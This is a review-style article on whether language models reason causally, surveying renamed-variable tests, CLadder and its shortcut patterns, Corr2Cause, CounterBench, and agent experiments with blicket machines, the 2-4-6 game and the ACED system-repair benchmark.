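That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The hard version was designed to include misleading false causes, so the questions became both newer and harder. A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to news from before the cut-off dates and check whether the scores recover. The models are also old, and the questions come with background text, so a correct answer could depend on reading comprehension.

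### Renamed variables

Another approach is to rename the variables in a causal problem. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaces "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂ but leaves the graph, the probabilities and the correct answer unchanged. A system that works from the graph and the numbers should score the same on both versions.

The main test used 1,500 yes/no questions from CLadder, a benchmark whose questions include the causal relations and probabilities. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

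| Kind of question | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Among the intervention questions, accuracy dropped most (10.7 points) on those asking whether a treatment changes an outcome, which are the closest to statements in ordinary text. By topic, accuracy fell by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for those about smoking, but rose by 8.8 for those about water. For nine larger models with 70 to 671 billion parameters, the average drop on intervention questions was 6.7 points. Switching to placeholders made almost no difference when the original question already used nonsense words, so the placeholders themselves probably weren't confusing the models.

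The small models could barely answer the association questions in either version. With the original names they already scored about 50%, which is what guessing scores on yes/no questions, so renaming could hardly lower their accuracy. The association result is therefore weak evidence for Yu and Zhou's interpretation that renaming doesn't simply make questions harder. The experiment does show that much of the models' modest success on intervention questions came from the names.

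Yu and Zhou also report drops of about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE for the larger models, but these are weak evidence that the models don't reason causally. Neither benchmark comes with a graph, so the method replaced every noun in the question and the answers. Even a person can't say what would have happened if X₁ had not dropped X₂ on X₃, because whether X₂ breaks depends on whether it is a vase or a cushion.

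The CLadder scores were based on each model's first word, without any reasoning steps, and covered no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Effects were smaller in two earlier tests of GPT-4 models. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* reports that GPT-4 lost 5.34 points on CLadder's nonsense version. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on how an intervention changes a given graph, and found very similar results whether the variables had random names or came from the Tübingen pairs.

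*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that mention the same three events but have opposite answers. One pair asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). Models train on one question of each pair and are tested on the other, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong. Other pairs use the same two sentence patterns with the answers reversed, so the pattern alone doesn't reveal the answer.

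Models trained only on the answers did poorly, and those trained on intermediate reasoning steps did better. An irrelevant passage before the reasoning hurt models that wrote out their steps more than models whose training had gradually hidden the steps. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on answers alone teaches superficial matching. It doesn't rule out recall, because the questions don't state a causal graph and a model must already know that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams.

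### People and models on the same problems

If language models are called parrots because their causal judgements are unreliable, the reliability of people's judgements matters too. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 people from an earlier experiment. Both groups received stories in which two independent causes share one effect, which makes the effect a collider. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The models and people were told the state of some variables and rated the likelihood of another from 0 to 100. Different versions of a story swapped high and low for the causes, so that background knowledge would not give away the answer.

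Pearl's example of two coins illustrates how a good reasoner should handle a collider. Given at least one tail, the first coin is tails with probability 2/3. Learning that the second is tails lowers this to 1/2, and learning that it is heads raises it to 1. Psychologists call this explaining away. Before the effect is known, learning the state of one cause should not change the probability of the other.

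People explained away only weakly, and wrongly judged one cause to be more likely when the other was present. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, then Claude 3 Opus, and both did so more than people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did the opposite, treating the second cause as evidence for the first. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent. A simple causal model with four adjustable numbers fitted the judgements of Claude (correlation 0.89) and GPT-4o (0.88) better than those of people (0.78).

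*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Some versions of the task replaced the variable names with strings of ten random characters, and others added irrelevant text. In the example above, the first cause is 0.5 less probable when the second is present than when it is absent. This drop was about 0.1 for people and typically much larger for the models. Most models also treated the causes as independent of each other. Irrelevant text made the models less consistent, especially with random names, but asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored their consistency.

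Recall of causal facts is a poor explanation for these results, since no text discusses the random strings. But the prompts stated the causal graph, so the models only had to apply it. The stories don't give the base rates or the strengths of the causes, so the study can't show whose probabilities were right. People seem to have allowed for causes that the stories didn't mention, which may be the better approach outside a puzzle, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient.

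*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that small changes in the wording of everyday causal questions led both people and language models to make seemingly unpredictable errors. Sensitivity to wording alone therefore doesn't show that a system lacks causal reasoning, unless we would say the same of people.

### Facts or definitions?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Zečević and colleagues associate understanding with learning from physical measurements, and hold that a model that has only read a result knows it but doesn't understand it. By this standard, most people don't understand that altitude affects temperature, because they learned it from others. But the paper's formal definition of a causal model is broader than its title suggests. A machine learning model counts as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right fact about interventions, wherever that fact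 came from. GPT-4 meets this definition for a great many questions, which leaves little for Kıcıman and colleagues to dispute.

The factual disagreement is about how far models' correct answers extend beyond what they have read. There is fairly good evidence that capable models can apply causal relations stated in the prompt to new names, though small models often fail when they answer without reasoning steps. There is much less evidence that models can answer correctly about relations that neither the prompt nor the training text states. The partial success on the Alzheimer's graph is compatible with both views. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* cites a 2023 study concluding that models identify known relations from memory but fail to infer new ones from statistics. The formal tests address whether models can make such inferences.

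If models did as well on newly discovered causal relations as on equally difficult old ones, and experts agreed on the answers, it would be hard to defend the parrot conjecture, which holds that models only repeat causal facts from their training text. If accuracy on the new relations fell to chance, or depended on how often the training text had stated each exact relation, the claim that models reason about causes would lose most of its support.

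A more decisive experiment would control the training text, since it may be infeasible to find out what process generated a commercial model's data. Researchers could train a model on descriptions of many invented systems, each stating that A affects B and B affects C, and include the resulting effect of A on C for only some of them. If the model then gave the right effect for the others, with none of the links in the prompt, it would have worked out a causal fact that was not in its training text. This would show that training on text can produce the ability, but not that any particular commercial model answers this way. Li and colleagues used a similar method when they removed every Othello game with a particular opening from the training data.

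## Do high scores on formal causal tests show causal reasoning?

A language model can answer "Does altitude affect temperature?" from memory. Formal causal tests try to prevent this by stating the relevant facts in the question and asking only what follows from them. A program writes the questions and calculates the correct answers, so researchers can produce as many new questions as they like. The variables are often named with letters or invented words.

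### Corr2Cause: from correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called Corr2Cause. In one item, A, B and C form a closed system in which A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The model must decide whether A directly affects C.

The answer is yes. If C caused both A and B, or lay on a chain between them, A and B would correlate. Since they don't, C must be a collider with arrows from both. In a simpler item, the only premise is that A and B correlate, and the question is whether A directly affects B. The answer is no, because B might affect A instead.

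To build the test, Jin and colleagues listed all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables and grouped them into Markov equivalence classes, whose members imply the same independences. Each question gives the correlations and independences for one class and a possible relation between two variables, such as a direct effect or a common cause. The answer is yes only if the relation holds in every graph in the class. A perfect solver would therefore make the same inferences as the PC algorithm, but from a verbal description instead of data.

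About 15% of the answers in the test set are yes, so a program that always answers no is right 84.8% of the time. GPT-4 was right 64.6% of the time in April 2023. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 100, which gives no credit for always answering no. GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with about 26 for always answering yes. BART, a small model, scored 33.4, the highest of the 17 models they tried. GPT-4 identified none of the true direct effects.

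After fine-tuning on some 200,000 questions, a model called RoBERTa scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposed relations, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B, C became Z, Y, X. They found that some phrases in the original questions, such as "a cause for", indicated that the answer was probably no. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned these patterns along with, or instead of, the causal rules.

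Low scores on this test don't necessarily show an inability to reason about causes. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, suggest that people would also fail to find causes from a list of independence statements if they didn't know the algorithm. So GPT-4's failure shows that it hadn't mastered a technical procedure, but it may still make sound everyday judgements about causes.

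### CLadder: from a graph to an answer

CLadder, the benchmark from which Yu and Zhou took their renamed questions, tests calculation instead. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes it as a test of reasoning about causal effects. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item consists of a causal graph, a question, a program that calculates the yes-or-no answer, and a template that turns these into ordinary language. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels.

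In one item, a man blowing out a candle makes a room dark if the candle has wax, which it does. The question is whether the room would be dark if the man had not blown out the candle, and the correct answer is no. Another version replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother, so a model has to follow the stated rule instead of common sense.

Other items involve probabilities. A typical one describes the graph, gives the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, and asks whether the treatment would raise the chance of the outcome. Some items also give several other probabilities.

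Early models did poorly on these tests. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different ages on 9,866 new questions generated with CLadder's program. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 55.5% correctly, little better than guessing, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly. As late as May 2025, *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Babu Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) found that all the models it tested still had difficulty, especially with counterfactuals.

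Models that reason step by step before answering now do much better. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.5 94.7%. GPT-5.5 did about as well on older versions of the test whose stories contradict common sense (95.2%) or use other uninformative content (94.1%), so recalled causal facts can't explain its score.

### What Clarke and colleagues found

Clarke and colleagues argue that these scores are still poor evidence of causal reasoning, because the program that writes the questions leaves patterns in them. They found several:

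- In questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the answer, even when the question contains seven.
- One type of question concerns two independent causes of the same effect. If it asks whether one cause affects the other, the answer is always no, and if it asks whether one does *not* affect the other, the answer is always yes. The numbers play no part.
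- In the easy version of the test, a given story nearly always has effects in the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough.

To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest on superficial features of the questions. These included the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether certain words such as "increase" or "instead of" appeared. The forest had no causal graph or method for causal inference, but it correctly answered 86.8% of the questions it hadn't trained on.

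They also fine-tuned four open models that had probably never seen CLadder. These models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before training. After training on 2,000 public examples, all four exceeded 80% on the newly generated questions, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) improved about as fast as the largest (32 billion). Clarke and colleagues think commercial models have probably learned the same patterns, because many copies of CLadder have been online since 2023.

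In the next experiment, five frontier models (the most capable available) answered questions with the background statement, the description of the graph, or both removed. Their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answers impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

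Finally, they deleted one word or symbol at a time and asked GPT-5.2 each altered question 100 times. In one question, which the model had always answered correctly, removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer wrong nearly every time. On an almost identical question with different variable names, the model was right only 8% of the time even before any deletion.

### Could the models be reasoning anyway?

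The experiment with missing graphs is less damaging than it looks, because a model can often guess the graph from the rest of the question. Take the first section's two graphs, Z → X, Z → Y and the chain X → Z → Y. Someone describing the first would naturally state how likely X is for each value of Z, while someone describing the chain would state how likely Z is for each value of X. Either graph can produce either set of numbers, so the guess isn't a strict deduction, but it is a sensible way to read an incomplete question. Ordinary variable names also give hints about the graph.

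About a quarter of the questions (2,400 of 9,866) ask for an overall probability or a correlation, which can be calculated from the numbers without the graph. Removing the graph would therefore not lower a perfect reasoner's score on these questions.

Changing the graph would be more informative than deleting it. Given the table in the first section, the answer to "Does setting X to 1 make Y more likely?" is "no" under the first graph and "yes" under the chain. A model that ignores the graph would give the same answer to both versions. Clarke and colleagues did not run this test.

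The result with missing probabilities can also be explained, at least in part, by guessing from the numbers that remain. Suppose a question gives two probabilities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and asks whether the second is higher. If the first is 0.9 and the second is missing, the best guess is no, which is right 90% of the time. Averaged over all values of the first, the best guess is right 75% of the time. So when one number is missing, accuracy above 50% doesn't show that a model is using patterns specific to CLadder.

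This argument doesn't apply when all the probabilities are missing. The model's advantage must then come from the story or the wording. The story could help through common knowledge, since the generated questions used ordinary words, or through patterns in how the program generated them. Deleting the numbers from questions with nonsense words would help separate these two explanations.

The scores by type of question are the best evidence on what the models are doing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

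| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2, direct answer | GPT-5.2, with reasoning | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 76.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 82.4 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Whether one cause of a shared effect affects the other | 100.0 | 50.7 | 58.6 | 94.5 |
| Overall probability of an outcome | 93.8 | 74.9 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
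| Effect that passes through another variable | 81.5 | 72.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules, like the candle | 48.6 | 62.2 | 88.9 | 94.0 |

The forest did no better than guessing on the counterfactuals with fixed rules, while the reasoning models were right about 90% of the time. The forest's superficial features therefore can't explain how the models answer these questions, though a language model might have learned subtler patterns that those features miss.

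The questions about a shared effect have the simplest pattern in CLadder, and the forest exploited it perfectly. GPT-5.2 answered only 58.6% of them correctly even with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. Models that had thoroughly learned CLadder's patterns should have found these questions the easiest. A sound reasoner should also have found them easy, because one cause doesn't affect another just because they share an effect. These scores are therefore evidence against both thorough pattern learning and sound reasoning.

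Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about the overall probability of an outcome from 74.9% to 99.1%. Both figures come from a model with the same name and presumably the same training data, so exposure to CLadder alone can't explain the difference. These questions require several steps of arithmetic, which reasoning should help with. The word-deletion experiment used questions of this type, and Clarke and colleagues seem to have run it on GPT-5.2 without reasoning. If so, it shows how fragile the model's answers are without reasoning, but doesn't test its answers with reasoning.

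The evidence that the models have seen CLadder is suggestive. Newer models score higher, but they are also more capable in general, so their higher scores may not come from exposure to CLadder. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Maasch and colleagues in which the OpenAI model o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being prompted to. The fine-tuning experiment shows that exposure can raise scores a great deal, but five passes through thousands of labelled examples is much more intensive than having those examples somewhere in a huge body of training text. An earlier study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which Clarke and colleagues also cite, ranked CLadder among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts.

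Clarke and colleagues showed that a score of 87% on CLadder requires no causal reasoning, which undermines many claims based on the total score. This doesn't show that current reasoning models get their answers from shortcuts, and the results on counterfactuals suggest that shortcuts are not the whole explanation.

### CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues' last argument is that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to a similar test. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote 1,200 yes-or-no questions about what would happen if certain events did not occur. Each question has five to nine events with invented names, and exactly half of the answers are yes. In one of them:

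- Nuv brings about three other events: Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog happens when Druk doesn't, and leads to Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough to produce Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox.

Would Wrox still happen if neither Nuv nor Splee happened? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. A model given a standard step-by-step prompt wrongly concluded that Plog would not occur, because it assumed that an absent cause always means an absent effect.

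Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% accuracy on 200 of the questions. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. The table compares direct answers with two prompting methods. CausalCoT, from the CLadder paper, tells the model to extract the graph, classify the question and then derive the answer. CoIn, Chen and colleagues' own method, adds worked examples and makes the model work out one event at a time and check its results.

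| Model | Direct answer | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could therefore solve most of these problems once the prompt spelled out the procedure. CoIn raised accuracy on CLadder's counterfactual questions from 64% to 79%, so the procedure also helps on a test it wasn't designed for.

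Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. For models without reasoning, this matches Chen and colleagues' result for direct answers. Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored at chance with reasoning (50.3% and 52.1%), although they had answered about 94% and 93% of CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals correctly.

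Clarke and colleagues infer that the models' success on CLadder depends on patterns specific to CLadder. Alternatively, the models may interpret CounterBench's questions differently from its writers. CoIn's worked examples teach the procedure and also the intended reading, for instance that an event with no remaining cause does not occur. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same examples would test this. If its score rose to GPT-4o's level, it would have failed because of how it read the questions, not because it couldn't trace causes.

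Some test questions may have no correct interpretation. In one worked example in Chen and colleagues' prompt, pexu causes kraz, and pexu without kraz causes hwax. If there are no other causes, kraz occurs whenever pexu does, so hwax can never occur. But the question is what would have happened without kraz, given that someone observed hwax.

The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above every commercial model. This result is hard to reconcile with how Clarke and colleagues use the test. The forest had failed on CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals, and CounterBench contains only fixed-rule counterfactuals, so it must have found a superficial pattern in CounterBench as well. That pattern may involve the word "or", which is one of the forest's features. In a simple chain, removing the first event prevents the last, so the answer is no, but with an "or" the last event can still occur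 another way.

High scores on CounterBench are therefore no more reliable as evidence of reasoning than high scores on CLadder. The models' low scores do show a real failure under those instructions, but they also weaken the argument about exposure. CounterBench has been online since early 2025, yet models released in 2026 had evidently not learned its patterns. Publishing a test does not guarantee that models will learn its patterns, although CLadder has been copied far more widely.

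### Realistic questions and fair marking

Formal tests also leave out much of what makes causal inference difficult in practice. Jin and colleagues mention an old observation that female university students tended to do better than male ones. Women had needed exceptional results to be admitted, so the two groups had been selected differently. CLadder's questions specify the causal graph, whereas an analyst looking at the grades would have to notice the difference in selection.

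*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du et al., 2025) tests models on statistical pitfalls of this kind. According to Clarke and colleagues, the paper shows that tests like CLadder miss problems such as selecting cases by a collider, and that models' conclusions depend on how the variables are labeled. The second finding matches the effect of renaming that Yu and Zhou measured.

Models show other weaknesses when they answer open-ended questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked models 220 questions about how the world would differ if some condition changed, and converted each written answer into a graph of events and mechanisms. The graphs often had missing links or broke into disconnected pieces, and some answers drifted from the question's premise. The fluent writing hid these gaps. This method usefully complements yes-or-no tests, where a model can be right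 for bad reasons, but it depends on converting prose into a graph accurately, which is difficult.

Marking can also make models look worse than they are. Yang and colleagues criticise tests that mark an explanation by how many words it shares with a model answer, since two explanations can make the same point in different words. They also found answer keys that were simply wrong. Formulas raise the same problem. The adjustment formula from the first section can also take this form:

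Σ_z P(Y=1, X=1, Z=z) / P(X=1 given Z=z)

A marker that compares symbols would reject this version if the answer key contained the original. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He and colleagues, 2026) is about correct answers that ordinary marking misses.

### Training models on causal problems

If a model is weak at formal causal problems, developers can train it on more of them. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports large gains from fine-tuning on data from simulated causal models. Clarke and colleagues object that the paper doesn't check whether the gains come from reasoning or from patterns in the data. RoBERTa's results on Corr2Cause showed that a fine-tuned model can answer new questions from the same source almost perfectly and then fail when the wording changes.

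In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) try to make such shortcuts harder to learn. A language model writes SCMs as short computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. A language model also translates the programs into prose, so training covers both forms.

The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so recalled facts give the model little help. For interventions and counterfactuals, the model must give the value of every variable that the rules determine. With ten yes-or-no variables, a random guess is right once in 1,024 times, compared with once in two for a single variable.

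Building the programs step by step also made them more reliable. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, successfully turned a clinical stroke scale into a program in 52 of 100 attempts when it added one variable at a time, compared with 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once.

Astorga and colleagues report that training on these programs improved performance on new medical problems, prose descriptions, and other researchers' tests. The trained models also outperformed larger models from the same family that lacked this training. Improvement on other researchers' tests is better evidence than improvement on new questions from the same program, because learning the quirks of one program shouldn't help with another.

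Superficial patterns can transfer too, so even that evidence isn't conclusive. The random forest did well on CounterBench, and the scores of Clarke and colleagues' four open models on that benchmark rose from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions. The strongest check would be to change the causal graph or the rules, keep the wording almost identical, and see whether a trained model's answers change as they should.

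CLadder, CounterBench and CauSim test only whether a model can calculate with stated rules. Corr2Cause requires the model to infer causes, but it supplies a complete and accurate list of the correlations. None of these tests requires the model to collect data or choose an experiment.

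## Can language-model agents find causes by running experiments?

Someone investigating a real system must decide what to test and then draw a conclusion from the results. Psychologists study this ability in children with the blicket detector, a machine that only certain objects, called blickets, can light up. Any one blicket lights up an OR machine, but an AND machine lights up only when blickets are used together.

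### Children and reward-trained agents

Kosoy and colleagues had 85 four- and five-year-olds explore a machine with three new objects. Some of the children had first watched one AND machine and one OR machine, while the others had watched demonstrations that fitted both rules. Children who had seen both kinds of machine tried an average of 5.4 of the seven possible combinations of objects, and the others tried 3.8. In every group, children were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made mistakes.

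In the companion study of learning algorithms, Kosoy and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents on a symbolic version of the task for up to 3 million steps. Agents with memory learned the machines they trained on but did badly on machines they had not seen in training. They could tell AND machines from OR machines but could not identify which objects were blickets.

The researchers suspect that the agents mostly memorised patterns, and add that there may have been too little variety to learn from. Three objects allow only three pairs of blickets, so holding out one pair leaves an agent two examples from which to learn a general method. Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, which did learn a general method, trained on tens of thousands of graphs. A four-year-old also has years of experience with switches and machines.

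### Language models and the AND rule

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) report in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents reliably worked out OR machines, which any one cause can activate, but failed on AND machines, which need causes in combination. Adults tend to show the same bias, and young children are less prone to it.

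*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* tested six models on machines with four objects, two of which were blickets (the study used a different made-up word). The models chose their own tests and then had to name the exact set of blickets and the rule, so there were 32 possible answers. The table gives the share of fully correct answers. For each rule, the study ran 24 trials per model and tested 51 adults.

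| | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse on AND machines, and so did the adults. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both kinds of machine. The study also compares the models with a group of top human performers, but it chose that group by accuracy, so their perfect score is a result of the selection.

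An AND machine is harder mainly for someone who starts by testing single objects. Testing each of the four objects alone solves an OR machine with two blickets. If the machine stays off all four times, the rule must be AND. Four more tests, each leaving out one object, then identify the blickets, because the machine stays off whenever a blicket is missing. Eight tests are therefore always enough. On the AND machines they solved, adults averaged 11.2 tests and GPT-5 averaged 10.4, so neither was especially efficient.

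In the study by Alderete and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard AND and OR machine, so the bias towards assuming that any one object is enough seems to affect only some models.

### Testing a guess

An agent can also choose uninformative tests because it looks for confirmation. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8-10-12 and hear that it fits. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple that fit the guess would also fit the rule. Proposing 3-5-9, which fits the rule but not the guess, would expose the mistake.

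Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a version of this game with up to 45 turns. They tested eleven set-ups, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Every set-up proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and set-ups that proposed more triples that contradicted their guess tended to do better.

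Prompts developed to reduce the same bias in people raised average success from 42% to 56% in set-ups where the model reasoned before answering, but had mixed results in the others. One such prompt tells the model to take a property of its last triple and construct the opposite. Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on number games played with this prompt. Those models then did better on blicket machines without the prompt, though less well than the original models did with it.

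The evidence linking confirmation to failure is partly correlational, and a result on reasoning complicates it. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it ran a lower ratio of contradictory to confirming tests.

The measure also suits the number game better than the blicket task. Suppose A and B together light the machine, and the agent guesses that either one is enough. Testing A alone counts as a confirming test because the guess predicts light. But if the rule is AND, the machine will stay off, refuting the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the general point that a confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad, and an agent biased towards OR tends to make such guesses.

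### A rule that changes

The standard machines were too easy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Alderete and colleagues changed the rule without notice after the machine had lit up a certain number of times. In the hardest version, two objects together lit up the machine at first, but later only a different set of three did.

The study compared the plain model with two kinds of added structure. One was a four-stage plan in which the agent tested single objects, tested combinations, reviewed its hypotheses and verified its answer. The other added monitors, which used a smaller model to check the recent steps for particular kinds of trouble. If this model judged that a rule had stopped working, the program told the agent and added a stage for investigating the change. Each version played 50 games.

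| | Plain model | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all games | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Triggered the change but answered before any further evidence | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct when it had seen evidence of the change | 73% | 94% | 95% |

The plan made the agent better at finding the new rule, but it also led the agent to trigger the change and then submit the old answer. The monitors mostly fixed this problem.

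The researchers wrote the monitors in advance, knowing that the rule could change, so the monitors supplied an idea that the agent would otherwise have had to think of. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their agent selects from prepared ideas and doesn't form new ones. The additions gave no reliable benefit when the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, or when the order of placing them mattered. All the results come from one family of models.

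### Repairing a broken system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task closer to an engineer's. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a battery factory, has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. A hidden structural causal model generates all the data.

The agent receives a report listing about 25 controls and 26 signals, with their units and usual levels. On each turn it can do one of four things:

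- measure 400 units of the system as it currently runs
- set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units
- run Python code on the data collected so far
- submit an answer.

Some controls act on the cause of the problem, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing. The controls have realistic names, but the program assigns their roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal what each one does.

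The agent sees a reported outcome but never the true objective, which determines its score. The score is the share of the best fix's improvement that the agent's fix achieves:

score = (objective with the agent's fix − objective with no fix) / (objective with the best fix − objective with no fix)

In one greenhouse, raising the irrigation frequency from 12.1 to 25.6 pulses a day increases the weekly yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre. If that is the best fix, one that raised the yield to 900 would achieve 210/350 of the best fix's gain and score 0.6. A fix needs a score of at least 0.9 to pass.

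The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, the signals that only correlate with the outcome, and the direction of each lever's effect. Chen and colleagues accept a repair only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

The study tested 12 models on 54 worlds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its repairs accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, averaged over three runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%, and several scored 0%. Scores varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol had 43%, 22% and 31% accepted on the same worlds, so only large gaps between models are informative.

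### Where the investigations stopped

Because the program specifies what every setting would do, Chen and colleagues could check how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which selected models reached each stage in their first run.

| | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
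|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of all 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models failed at different points. Llama 4 Maverick rarely tested a true lever on its own. Claude Opus 5.5 often did, but not always in the helpful direction, and the records can hide that direction or make it look reversed. The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a true lever in the helpful direction, but in about half of the worlds they never found the right dose or the second control they needed.

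Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed at the final choice. GPT-6.1 Sol also recommended a few working fixes that it had not tried. Only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause.

### Nine causal structures

Each world has one of nine causal structures, designed so that a fix chosen from correlations alone will usually fail. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

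| Structure | What can mislead the agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A mere correlate of the outcome looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | The records include only some of the cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Reversal | The records suggest moving the lever the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Hidden cause | Only one setting can affect the cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
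| Surrogate | One control changes only the reported outcome | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Synergy | Two controls work mainly together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden subgroup | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 60 worlds per structure, while those for the GPT-6 models come from three runs on each of six worlds per structure. A 6% success rate for a GPT-6 model is therefore one success in 18 attempts.

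Problems with two independent causes are hard partly because fixing one cause looks like solving the whole problem. If each cause accounts for half the loss, an agent that removes only one produces a large, real improvement but scores only 0.5, which counts as a failure. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes.

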